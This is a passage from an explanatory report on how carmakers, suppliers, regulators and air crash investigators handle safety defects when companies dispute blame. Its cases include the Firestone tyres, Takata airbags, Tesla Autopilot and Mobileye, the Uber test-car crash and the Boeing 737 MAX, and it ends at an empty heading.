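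Both could be right. Ford seems to have asked a general question about performance and received the most flattering figures. Nasser regretted that Ford "did not ask Firestone the right questions sooner". Lampe said that Firestone judged its tyres by warranty returns, field surveys and tests, and had never used claims as a measure of performance. If so, the people who assessed tyres did not use evidence held by the people who paid claims. Nasser disputed this, saying that Firestone executives had admitted finding patterns of tread separation in the claims as early as 1998. Either way, Ford spent more than a year investigating without the most useful evidence, which Firestone already had.

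### Replacements abroad

Ford began receiving complaints about Firestone tyres from Saudi Arabia in July 1997. Engineers from both companies went to the region in June 1999. Firestone blamed low tyre pressure, bad repairs and worn-out tyres, which put most of the fault on drivers and repair shops. Ford was not convinced, and from August 1999 it replaced the tyres on Explorers in sixteen countries with other companies' tyres, free of charge.

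Ford did not tell NHTSA until the summer of 2000 that it had replaced tyres abroad. McDonald explains that US law would have required Ford to report replacing the tyres at home, but not replacing them abroad. Rodney Slater, the US Secretary of Transportation, told a Senate hearing that his department would have acted earlier if it had known.

A Ford memo from March 1999, quoted by the advocacy group Public Citizen, records that Firestone's lawyers had "major reservations" about notifying customers abroad. They believed that the US Department of Transportation would then have to be told too, since Firestone sold the same tyre in the United States. The memo is fairly direct evidence that Firestone discouraged a safety warning to avoid alerting a regulator, but it is a single document, written by Firestone's opponent in the later dispute and publicised by a group pressing for wider recalls.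 Ford went ahead with the replacements anyway, but it did not volunteer the information to the regulator either. A Ford spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that the company deserved credit for finding the problem.

### The tyre, the vehicle or the air pressure?

In December 2000 Ford and Firestone gave similar explanations for the tyre failures. In its root cause analysis, Firestone blamed a combination of the tyre's design, low pressure, heavy loads and the way the Decatur plant made its rubber. Ford also blamed a combination of design, manufacturing and conditions of use. *Firestone Tire Recall* (Rothberg, Bass and Thompson, 2001), a briefing for Congress, reported that Ford's data seemed to agree with many of Firestone's preliminary conclusions.

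Ford and Firestone hardened their positions as the question of further recalls came up. In May 2001 Firestone ended its 95-year supply relationship with Ford, saying that Ford would not acknowledge the Explorer's part in the accidents. Ford then announced that it would replace up to 13 million more Firestone tyres, at a cost of about $3 billion. Nine days later Firestone asked NHTSA to investigate the Explorer. The Christian Science Monitor editorial *Cars, Tires, and Truth* (2001) complained that the fight had not made the safety issues much clearer.

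Firestone argued that any radial tyre can lose its tread, and that a driver should then be able to pull over safely. It said the Explorer gave an average driver too little margin of control. It also criticised Ford's recommended pressure of 26 pounds per square inch (psi), which left little room for overloading or a slow leak. It pointed out that the claim rate for the same tyres was eight times as high on Explorers as on Ford's Ranger pickup.

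Ford's best evidence was a comparison of Firestone's tyres with Goodyear's, which it had fitted to about half of its new Explorers between 1995 and 1997. Ford used about 2.4 million tyres from each company and recommended 26 psi for both. The Firestone tyres led to 486 claims for tread separation, while the Goodyear tyres led to one. Because the vehicle and recommended pressure were the same, this is close to a controlled experiment, and the difference in claims is hard to explain without a serious weakness in Firestone's tyres.

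But the same tyres failed more often on Explorers than on Rangers, which shows that the vehicle mattered too. NHTSA accepted this difference and explained that the Explorer was heavier and had a lower recommended tyre pressure, particularly at the rear. Ford said that most of the Rangers had gone to cooler northern states. Ford had apparently chosen 26 psi for the Explorer to give a smoother ride and better handling, and Firestone had agreed to it. NHTSA said that Firestone should have changed the design if it doubted that its tyres could cope.

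The accidents therefore resulted partly from the combination of tyre and vehicle. The Explorer put heavy strain on a weak tyre, but the tyre contributed more, since Goodyear's tyres held up on the same vehicle.

The dispute improved some of the evidence. Heat weakens the rubber between the belts, so both companies wanted to know how hot the tyres ran. Ford first measured the temperature by imaging the tyre's surface. Firestone criticised that method and pushed a needle thermometer into the tyre after it had stopped. Ford then embedded a probe that took readings while the tyre turned, which NHTSA considered the most accurate method. Both companies found that Firestone's tyres ran hotter than Goodyear's. In one of Ford's tests, a Goodyear tyre at only 12 psi was cooler than a Firestone tyre at 36 psi. The companies probably wouldn't have measured the temperature in three ways if they hadn't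 expected each other to challenge the results.

### What NHTSA tested and decided

NHTSA investigated whether Firestone's recall had gone far enough. It examined similar tyres that Firestone had made for Ford but not recalled, mostly from plants in North Carolina and Quebec.

NHTSA collected Firestone tyres at random from hot states, along with competitors' tyres from other SUVs. A laboratory examined more than 300 with shearography, a laser technique that reveals hidden separations by photographing a tyre before and after stressing it. The agency sorted the results into seven stages of damage. Among the Firestone tyres with at least 30% tread wear, about 30% had reached one of the four worst stages. Only one of the competitors' tyres had reached any of those stages.

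A second laboratory then cut many of the tyres open. Firestone had used a thinner strip of rubber between the edges of the belts than its competitors, and this strip slows the first cracks. In some tyres, the rubber elsewhere between the belts was only 0.05 millimetres thick, so the steel cords were almost touching. Firestone's own minimum was 0.46 millimetres.

Firestone argued that the tyres it had not recalled had a far better claims record than the recalled ones. NHTSA replied that this was only because they were newer. When it compared tyres from the same factory after the same time in service, the unrecalled tyres had done about as badly, and in some cases much worse.

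On 4 October 2001 NHTSA made an initial decision that the tyres produced before May 1998 were defective when fitted to SUVs. This covered about 3.5 million tyres, according to *Separations, Blow-Outs, and Fallout* (McDonald, 2004). The decision left out tyres on pickups, which were much less likely to crash after a tread separation. It also left out newer tyres, because Firestone had thickened the rubber strip in the spring of 1998 and too little time had passed to know whether this worked. Firestone had described that change as part of its "continuous improvement" process. Firestone still disagreed with the findings, but it agreed to replace the older tyres and chose to include those on Ford pickups, according to *NHTSA says Firestone tire replacement program satisfies its concerns* (Modern Tire Dealer).

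NHTSA did not need to settle the argument about the cause to reach this decision. Under a 1975 court ruling about General Motors wheels, it can establish a defect from a part's record of failures alone, without identifying the engineering fault. Firestone had likewise recalled tyres in August 2000 before it could explain why they failed. NHTSA said it "cannot be a referee" between the companies and left the courts to decide who should pay.

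It did explain why Ford's replacement programme was not enough. Ford's offer did not cover the tyres on other companies' vehicles. Owners are also more likely to respond to a finding that a tyre is defective than to a carmaker's offer of free replacements, particularly when the tyre maker insists the tyre is safe. The companies' public disagreement was therefore making the programme less effective.

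In February 2002, NHTSA refused Firestone's request to open an investigation into the Explorer, in an announcement carried by The Auto Channel as *MothraVGodzilla The Final Chapter* (2002). Firestone had tested the Explorer and four other SUVs, and had narrowed its complaint from all Explorers to two-wheel-drive models from 1995 onwards. The agency said that neither Explorers as a whole nor those models were more likely than comparable SUVs to go out of control after a rear tyre lost its tread. The claims data also showed no significant difference in how often such a failure led to a crash.

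The refusal did not establish that the Explorer was safe. NHTSA noted that SUVs in general were prone to roll over, and that rollovers accounted for 62% of deaths in SUVs in 2000, compared with 22% in passenger cars. Public Citizen had already disputed the comparison with other SUVs, arguing that NHTSA's own tables showed more rollovers per 100 crashes for the Explorer. Even if the Explorer was no worse than its competitors, that would be weak evidence of its safety if the whole class had a stability problem.

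By late 2003 Firestone had settled more than 1,300 lawsuits. In a class action settlement approved in 2004 it agreed, among other things, to spend $41.4 million on making certain tyres better suited to high speeds. According to a newspaper report cited by Rothberg and colleagues, Congress and regulators had proposed stricter tyre standards after an earlier Firestone recall, a huge one for tread separation in 1978, but the standards stayed as they were.

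### The early-warning reports

Congress responded to the Ford and Firestone hearings with the *Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act* (2000), which became law less than three months after the recall. It closed the two gaps that had kept NHTSA uninformed.

Carmakers and makers of vehicle equipment must now tell NHTSA within five working days when they decide on a safety recall or similar campaign abroad, if they sell the same or a substantially similar product in the United States. They must also send early-warning data, including claims for deaths and serious injuries, totals for property damage, and any campaigns to repair or replace products. A 2025 NHTSA notice shows that both kinds of report are still required.

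A company must report a death or serious injury when somebody alleges that a defect caused it, even if nobody has proved the claim. The company can therefore report without admitting fault or waiting for a dispute to end. This only partly solves the problem of the component maker with the damaging test result, because the company must report the claims it receives but can still withhold its explanation.

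Lying to NHTSA about a fatal defect can bring up to 15 years in prison. A person who did not know that the violation would lead to a serious accident can avoid punishment by correcting the report within a reasonable time. Civil fines were originally capped at $15 million for a related series of violations, far less than the $3 billion Ford spent on tyres.

The Act gave regulators more information than it gave other companies. It restricts what NHTSA may publish from the early-warning data, unless the agency decides that publication would help it deal with defects. In practice, NHTSA publishes death and injury claims but keeps most warranty data and field reports confidential, so a carmaker can't easily see that a competitor is having trouble with a shared part.

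The system also depends on companies filing complete reports. Honda, one of the largest carmakers in the country, didn't.

### Takata's airbags

Takata, a Japanese component maker, supplied airbag inflators to most of the world's large carmakers. An inflator is a metal canister holding propellant, which burns in a fraction of a second to fill the airbag. In some of Takata's inflators, the propellant burned too violently, and the canister burst and threw metal fragments at drivers and passengers. NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths in the United States, and the recalls there have covered about 67 million inflators.

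The first known rupture of a Takata airbag in a car on the road happened in a Honda Accord in Alabama in 2004. Honda and Takata treated it as an anomaly. After three more ruptures in 2007, Takata attributed the problem to a manufacturing fault, and in November 2008 Honda recalled about 4,000 cars. The following May, an airbag killed 18-year-old Ashley Parham in Oklahoma, in an Accord that the recall had not covered. Honda soon recalled several hundred thousand more cars.

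For the next few years Takata kept finding new manufacturing faults, including a poorly performing press at its factory in Washington state and propellant exposed to moisture in Mexico. Each explanation justified recalling the inflators made on particular equipment or dates. By 2013 the recalls had spread to Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and BMW. These were narrow repairs of the kind described earlier, because they left in place the assumption that the propellant itself was sound.

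Takata had also been deceiving its customers. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to wire fraud and pay $1 billion, including $850 million for carmakers and $125 million for injured people. According to the US Justice Department, Takata had given carmakers false and altered test reports from about 2000, and had hidden ruptures that occurred in tests. Takata wanted to sell inflators that didn't meet its customers' specifications. The deception started years before the Alabama crash, so fear of blame for an accident can't explain how it began. The later disputes helped expose the fraud. Honda reviewed documents that Takata had produced for investigators, said in November 2015 that it had seen evidence of manipulated data, and stopped using Takata's front airbag inflators in new models.

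Honda had also failed to report some of what it knew. In November 2014 it admitted leaving 1,729 claims of death or injury out of its early-warning reports since 2003. It blamed data-entry and coding errors and too narrow a reading of the rules. NHTSA fined it $70 million in January 2015, partly for other missing reports. Honda said only eight of the omitted claims involved Takata ruptures, so complete reports might not have revealed the airbag problem much sooner. They would still have given NHTSA more than twice as many claims from Honda to examine.

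Carmakers and regulators began replacing inflators on a larger scale before they understood the cause. In June 2014, at NHTSA's request, several carmakers started with cars in hot and humid places such as Florida and Puerto Rico, where most of the ruptures had happened. Takata supported this without admitting a defect. The campaigns removed dangerous inflators and supplied used ones for testing. But when NHTSA demanded a nationwide recall of driver's-side inflators that November, Takata refused, arguing in part that the law made recalls the carmakers' duty. It gave way in May 2015 and declared inflators in about 34 million vehicles defective, although the cause had still not been established.

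The explanation came from an investigation that ten carmakers, including Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors, agreed to fund jointly in December 2014. They chose David Kelly, a former acting head of NHTSA, to lead it and hired the rocket company Orbital ATK to do the technical work. In February 2016 the investigators reported that three things together caused the ruptures: a propellant based on ammonium nitrate with no drying agent, an inflator that let in moisture, and years of repeated heating in humid conditions. Inflators with no manufacturing fault would therefore also become dangerous with age. In May 2016 NHTSA added 35 to 40 million inflators to the recalls, which it scheduled by age and climate.

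The arrangement suited the carmakers because they all had the same parts and needed to know which cars were dangerous. No carmaker could shift much of the cost to another by slanting the result. Their shared interest in blaming Takata could have biased the study, but NHTSA compared it with two others, including one that Takata had commissioned from the Fraunhofer Institute in Germany, and found that all three broadly agreed.

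Replacing inflators before knowing the cause also meant that some owners received new ones of the same basic design, which needed replacing again later. That still seems better than waiting, since the old inflators were already killing people and the new ones would take years to become dangerous.

### Tesla and Mobileye

Tesla and Mobileye argued mostly in public. Mobileye, an Israeli company, supplied the camera chip and image-recognition software for the first version of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot drove under the trailer of a lorry turning across a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown.

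Tesla disclosed the crash on 30 June, saying that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. The next day Mobileye said that existing emergency braking systems were designed to prevent rear-end collisions, not to respond to vehicles crossing the road. It said its own products would be able to detect some crossing vehicles from 2018. Tesla answered that Autopilot combined many components and that its braking used radar as well as the camera. The high trailer had looked like an overhead road sign on radar.

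Late in July the companies announced that they would stop working together. In September Mobileye's chairman, Amnon Shashua, told Reuters that Tesla was "pushing the envelope in terms of safety". Tesla responded that Mobileye had learned of Tesla's plans to develop its own vision system and had tried to make Tesla stop. Mobileye denied this. It said that Shashua had raised concerns about hands-off driving with Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, in May 2015, and that Musk had agreed Autopilot would require hands on the wheel. According to Mobileye, Tesla then released a version that allowed drivers to take their hands off for long periods. Tesla disputed this account.

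If Mobileye's account is accurate, it had known of a danger in Tesla's design for a year before the crash that killed Brown. The public learned of the danger only through the companies' dispute, after their partnership had ended. Mobileye also had a commercial reason to give this account in September 2016, when it was trying to reassure other carmakers about its products.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but cannot impose rules, published its findings in September 2017. It agreed with Mobileye that the system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, so the camera's trouble with a white trailer explained less than Tesla had first suggested. The NTSB also found that Autopilot's design had allowed Brown to stop paying attention. He had used it for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and the car had detected his hands on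 the wheel for 25 seconds. The main causes, which the companies had not argued about, were the lorry driver's failure to give way and Brown's inattention.

In September 2016, a year before the report appeared, Tesla gave radar a larger role in Autopilot's braking, a change Musk said would probably have saved Brown. It also began locking drivers out of Autopilot if they repeatedly ignored warnings to hold the wheel. The next month Tesla started selling cars with its own vision software. Mobileye stopped supplying Tesla and continued to work on detecting crossing traffic for other customers.

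The NTSB made broader recommendations to Tesla and five other carmakers. It asked them to restrict such systems to the kinds of road they were designed for, and to find better ways than steering-wheel sensors to check that drivers were paying attention. By early 2020 all of them except Tesla had replied. Relations between Tesla and the NTSB had worsened in the meantime, and in 2018 the NTSB had removed Tesla as a party to another crash investigation.

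In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing its driver, Jeremy Banner. The car had no Mobileye parts. Replacing the supplier and relying more on radar had not solved the problem of crossing traffic. Tesla still let drivers use Autopilot on roads where such traffic was common, and this time the NTSB listed that decision among the causes. Tesla's warnings to drivers were also at issue in Benavides v. Tesla, a lawsuit over another Florida crash that spring. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers, and four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the new checks were good enough.

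### Uber and Volvo

After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the component makers quickly defended their products. Aptiv, which supplied parts of the Volvo's standard safety system, said publicly that Uber had switched its technology off, so the technology had not failed. The maker of the car's laser sensor said the device worked in the dark but did not control when the car braked. Mobileye ran its software on a video of the crash and reported that the software had detected Herzberg about a second before impact.

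Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking to keep two systems from controlling the car at once. Volvo later gave the NTSB simulations of what its braking might have done. In 17 of 20 variations the car avoided Herzberg, and in the other three it hit her at under 10 miles per hour. Volvo stood to benefit from this result, and simulations can't prove what would have happened on the road. But they concerned a specific choice that Uber could reverse, which made them more useful for preventing a repeat than a general denial of fault would have been.

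The NTSB's findings of November 2019 covered much more than the brakes. Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. Each time, it discarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it finally recognised an emergency, a one-second delay, which Uber had built in to avoid sudden stops for false alarms, held back the brakes. Uber was relying on the safety driver to step in, but she was looking at her phone.

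The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the immediate cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers too little, and having no adequate way to keep them from becoming complacent. It traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety plan or dedicated safety manager, and it had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash.

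By the time of the report, Uber had stopped testing for nine months, brought back the second crew member, removed the braking delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on while its own software drove. It had also begun to set up a formal system for managing safety. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, but the NTSB still explained the crash in detail. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. They charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. This outcome fits Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, although the driver's own conduct was clearly part of the cause.

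### When several carmakers use the same part

Under the US recall rule, 49 CFR Part 573, a company must report a safety defect to NHTSA within five working days of deciding that one exists. If only one carmaker uses a defective part, either the component maker or the carmaker can file the report. If several carmakers use it, the component maker must report the part, and each carmaker must report its own vehicles that contain it. NHTSA publishes these reports, so the component maker's filing also alerts carmakers that have not yet seen a failure.

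The rule keeps repair largely separate from fault. A carmaker must notify owners and fix its vehicles for free even when a supplier caused the defect. In NHTSA's example of a leaking fuel tank with bad welds, the carmaker must conduct the recall and can later try to recover the cost from the tank's maker. Tyres are the exception, because the tyre maker must recall them even if they came with a new vehicle. So NHTSA could tell Firestone that its complaints about the Explorer did not change its obligations.

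The weak point is that the five days begin only when a company decides there is a defect. Until then it has nothing to report, which gives it a reason to keep studying the question. NHTSA can argue that the company should have decided earlier, but only if it knows what the company knew. And if the company diagnoses the defect narrowly, its report will also be narrow, as happened with Takata until 2013.

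Automated driving has an additional reporting rule that applies even if no one has found a defect. Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required named companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems like Autopilot. The order covers companies that make the vehicles or their equipment and companies that operate the vehicles, but not private owners. A crash counts if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it, regardless of who was at fault.

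NHTSA loosened the order with its third amendment, in effect since June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. They must also report less serious crashes involving automated driving systems monthly, if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They no longer need to report a driver-assistance crash if the only notable result was that a vehicle needed towing.

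This reporting would have told NHTSA about the Williston and Tempe crashes within days, but it would have been less useful to another carmaker with the same camera or software. NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, the conditions the system was designed for and the description of the crash, and Tesla has often done so. Without those details, another carmaker can count the crashes but can't tell whether they involve a component it also uses.

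### How far each case got

The four cases are famous disasters, so they say little about the disputes that companies resolve quietly. They do show where learning stalled.

| Step | Ford and Firestone | Takata | Tesla and Mobileye | Uber and Volvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Firestone had crash claims from 1993; NHTSA investigated in 2000 | Honda and Takata knew of a rupture in 2004 | Mobileye says it warned Tesla in 2015 | Uber's risk assessment missed the dangers before the crash |
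| Explain | NHTSA in 2001, partly from both firms' tests | Ten carmakers' joint study in 2016 | NTSB in 2017 | NTSB in 2019 |
| Disclose | Ford did not report its replacements abroad | Takata falsified tests; Honda omitted claims | Mobileye's warning became public in 2016 | Volvo gave its simulations to the NTSB |
| Fix | Recalls and a thicker rubber strip | Recalls that grew for over a decade | More radar, driver lockouts, a new vision system | Volvo's braking left on, a second crew member |
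| Check and spread | NHTSA compared unrecalled tyres; Congress changed reporting | Later studies widened the recalls | A similar crash followed in 2019 | Uber adopted a safety system; no national requirement followed |

Suppliers and carmakers most clearly failed to disclose safety problems while they were still doing business together. Firestone reassured Ford, Takata deceived the carmakers it supplied, and Mobileye kept its concerns about Tesla private. Open disputes usually brought out more information, though each company chose what to reveal about the other. This suggests that a close business relationship can suppress a warning at least as effectively as a lawsuit can.

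The best explanations came from investigators who could use evidence from both sides, or from customers who shared the cost of investigating. But a good explanation did not ensure that the problem was fixed well. The NTSB understood the Williston crash well by 2017, but it could only recommend changes, and Tesla was free to keep selling a system that drivers could use on the same kind of road.

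## How does aviation learn from crashes when manufacturers and airlines disagree?

A serious air crash usually leads to two separate inquiries. Safety investigators explain what happened and recommend changes, while courts decide who was at fault and who pays. Manufacturers and airlines supply much of the expertise in the safety inquiry, and they may also be opponents in court.

### The international rules

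Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a treaty signed in 1944, governs the safety inquiry. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. Under it, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

The country where the aircraft crashed normally leads the investigation, although it can delegate the work. According to ICAO, the countries of the aircraft's registration, operator, designer and manufacturer may each appoint a representative, with advisers. A country whose citizens died may send an expert, who has fewer rights but can visit the scene and see information the lead country has approved for release.

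Companies take part in an investigation only through engineers who advise their country's representative. Boeing's engineers therefore work through the NTSB, and Airbus's usually work through the BEA, the French investigation authority. Component makers can take part in the same way. Air France Flight 447 crashed in international waters, so France, where the plane was registered, led the inquiry. The BEA's *Final Report* (2012) explains that the NTSB joined because an American company had made the engines.

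Annex 13 also protects some records, including cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and investigators' opinions. A country may release them for purposes other than accident investigation only if its authorities decide that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. The protection encourages pilots and engineers to speak openly, but it doesn't prevent a separate criminal inquiry.

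The lead country must send ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days. It should publish the final report within 12 months or as soon as possible, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. Before publication, it sends a draft to the other participating countries. They have 30 days to comment and can extend this to 60, according to IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations. The lead country should append any comment it rejects to the final report.

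Companies can also comment on draft reports. Jordan's aviation regulator, CARC, tells its investigators to send the draft to the airline and the manufacturer through their governments. It limits appended comments to technical points that remain in dispute. A manufacturer that disagrees with a finding therefore has an alternative to blocking the report, and readers can compare the two explanations.

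All this depends on the lead country publishing something, which ICAO can't force it to do. ACVFFI (2025), a federation of air crash victims' families, has raised the publication of final reports with ICAO.

### Inside an NTSB investigation

The NTSB brings companies into its investigations through what it calls the party system. The agency has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 in other kinds of transport, according to NTSB's *The Party System*, so it invites organisations with relevant expertise to help establish the facts. A typical investigation might include the aircraft manufacturer, the engine maker, the airline and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, is automatically a party by law, and the NTSB chooses the others.

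Each party to an NTSB investigation signs an agreement that keeps out lawyers, insurers, and anyone representing claimants or pursuing a lawsuit. The NTSB describes taking part as a privilege that confers no rights. The parties also promise not to claim legal privilege over what they learn through the investigation. A federal rule reproduced by FindLaw lets the NTSB share one party's confidential information with the others. A component maker with a damaging test result would therefore have to give it to investigators, who could show it to the integrator.

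The parties help collect and test evidence, but the NTSB's staff analyse it without them, and the agency's five board members vote on the probable cause. Parties can submit their own proposed findings, which the NTSB makes public.

Until the final report is published, only the NTSB may release information about the investigation. Parties to the investigation may not offer opinions or analysis to outsiders either, as the NTSB (2024) explained in a letter to Boeing. These rules prevent a company from using evidence it gained as a party to win a public argument, but the people who know most about a crash may have to keep quiet about it for a year or more. The NTSB can issue urgent recommendations in the meantime.

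A federal statute, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a damages suit over that accident. The NTSB interprets this as covering its conclusions, and it lets parties to a lawsuit use its separate factual reports. Anyone, including other manufacturers and airlines, can read the NTSB's explanation of the accident, but a jury deciding who pays damages can't rely on it. Companies still have an interest in influencing the conclusions, because a widely reported finding of probable cause affects reputations and settlement talks.

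### Can a likely defendant help to investigate itself?

In the late 1990s the NTSB's chairman, Jim Hall, asked the research institute RAND to study the party system. According to Salon (1999), critics worried that the system relied on potential defendants for key information, and they thought the NTSB did too little to make companies disclose evidence against themselves.

In 1996 a Boeing 747 flying as TWA Flight 800 exploded near New York after vapour in a fuel tank ignited, killing all 230 people on board. Boeing had studied overheating fuel tanks on a military version of the 747 in 1980, but the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, didn't receive the study until 1999.

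*Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), a RAND report, concluded that companies facing lawsuits had an inherent conflict of interest when they took part in an investigation. It recommended that the NTSB strengthen the party process, use more outside experts from universities and government laboratories, and describe causes more broadly. Naming a single "probable cause" gives each company a strong incentive to make sure another party is blamed.

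Defenders replied that every party has a conflict of interest, so the conflicts balance out. The manufacturer will challenge a finding that favours the airline, and the pilots' union will challenge both. Ford and Firestone's rival tyre tests show how this can improve evidence. But the argument fails when the parties have the same interest, or when only one holds the relevant document, as with Boeing's fuel tank study. Victims' families are also outside the system, although they have the strongest interest in a full account.

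The NTSB's other defence is that the parties provide technical expertise the agency may not have, as its guidance on what companies should expect after an accident explains (NTSB, 2024). An investigator with no ties to Boeing may not know how a particular Boeing system works. RAND's proposal to use more outside experts would help with metal fatigue or human behaviour, but less with software that only its developers understand.

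### When the NTSB enforces its rules

The NTSB's main sanction is to exclude a company from all or part of an investigation. In April 2018, it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, for releasing information before investigators had checked it. A Model X on Autopilot had hit a highway barrier, killing its driver, Walter Huang. Tesla had published data from the car and said that Huang had ignored warnings and had enough time to react. Tesla said it had withdrawn first because it would not stay silent for more than a year.

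The NTSB continued its investigation after Tesla lost party status, and could still require the company to provide evidence. In 2020 the NTSB reported that Autopilot had steered the car toward the barrier and that Huang had probably been distracted by a game on his phone. In its early statement, Tesla had described the driver's part in the crash but omitted Autopilot's steering.

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight near Portland, Oregon. That June a Boeing executive discussed possible causes at a media briefing. In *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), the NTSB accused the company of "blatantly" violating its rules. Swezey's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information* reported that Boeing remained a party to the investigation but lost access to its unpublished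 information. AVweb's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing For ‘Blatantly’ Violating Terms Of Agreement* added that Boeing had to appear under subpoena at a hearing, where it could not question the other parties. The NTSB warned that further violations could cost Boeing its party status, according to Axios' *Boeing sanctioned by NTSB for "blatantly" violating investigative rules* (2024).

Boeing apologised and said it had been trying to make clear its responsibility for the accident. The NTSB objected partly because Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the person who had worked on the plug, when the agency was looking for the cause. Tesla and Boeing were large companies that knew the rules, so the threat of exclusion evidently does not guarantee silence. The threat probably matters more to a company like Boeing, which will need to take part in many future investigations, than it did to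 Tesla.

### Who knew what about the 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and the crashes killed 346 people in total. In each crash, one faulty sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It could move the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, by up to 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when both the angle of attack and the acceleration force were high. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees for each activation and dropped the acceleration requirement,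 which meant that a single faulty sensor could activate it.

In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic, according to a US House committee that investigated the crashes. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond much faster. Boeing had a financial reason to present MCAS as unimportant, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots who already flew older 737s needed simulator training for the MAX.

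The FAA had approved MCAS, but the specialists who decided what pilots should learn about it knew only of the original high-speed version. In 2016 they agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 agreement to avoid prosecution, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived these specialists. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

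The suppliers built what Boeing ordered, except for one cockpit warning. Rockwell Collins, now part of Collins Aerospace, made the flight computer that ran MCAS and the software for the cockpit displays. Boeing wanted every MAX to have this warning, which appears when the two angle-of-attack sensors give different readings. The display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional extra, which about 80% of the fleet lacked. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, a few months after deliveries began. It decided that the missing warning did not affect safety and planned to correct the mistake in a software update due in 2020. It did not tell the airlines or the FAA until after the first crash.

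Xtra Aerospace, a repair shop in Florida, had worked on the Lion Air sensor in 2017. Indonesian investigators concluded that the shop had probably miscalibrated it, making its readings 21 degrees too high. The FAA revoked Xtra's repair licence in October 2019.

Lion Air fitted the sensor in Bali on 28 October 2018. Its mechanics could not show that they had tested it properly afterwards, because the photographs they supplied as proof were of another aircraft. That evening MCAS activated on a flight to Jakarta. With help from an extra pilot in the cockpit, the crew cut off power to the stabiliser's motor and flew on. But their maintenance entry mentioned neither the continuous stall warning nor their use of the cut-off switches, so the crew who took off in the same aircraft the next morning lacked information that would have helped them.

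Lion Air could have learned a good deal overnight from the near miss on the Bali flight. A warning that the sensors disagreed might have led the mechanics in Jakarta to the bad sensor, and a better maintenance entry might have kept the aircraft on the ground. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors involving all these organisations and did not rank them by blame.

### What Boeing disclosed between the crashes

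On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about faulty angle-of-attack readings and told pilots to cut off the stabiliser's motor if the nose kept going down. The FAA made the instructions mandatory the next day. Neither Boeing's bulletin nor the FAA's directive named MCAS. Boeing named it in a message to airlines on 10 November, and many pilots learned for the first time that their aircraft had the system.

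Boeing also began to redesign the software. At a meeting on 27 November, its executives told American Airlines' pilots' union that a change might be ready in about six weeks. The Indonesian investigators issued their preliminary report the same day. In its public response, Boeing drew attention to Lion Air's maintenance and noted that the previous crew had controlled the aircraft. Lion Air's co-founder Rusdi Kirana accused Boeing of blaming the airline and threatened to cancel its orders.

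In December the FAA estimated that, without a software change, MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the MAX keep flying because it expected the bulletin to control the risk until the new software arrived. The estimate became public a year later at a congressional hearing.

By the end of 2018, airlines knew that MCAS existed and how to switch it off. But they couldn't judge whether the new procedure was good enough, because they didn't know how slowly Boeing's test pilot had reacted or how many crashes the FAA thought likely.

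The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 cut off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They seem to have restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days of the crash.

Boeing's final fix went much further than the bulletin. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Every MAX warns pilots when the sensors disagree, and pilots train in a simulator. In September 2019 the NTSB reported that Boeing had tested how pilots responded to MCAS alone, without the many other warnings that a faulty sensor sets off. The NTSB asked the FAA to have manufacturers account for such combinations in other aircraft too.

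### Two explanations of the Ethiopian crash

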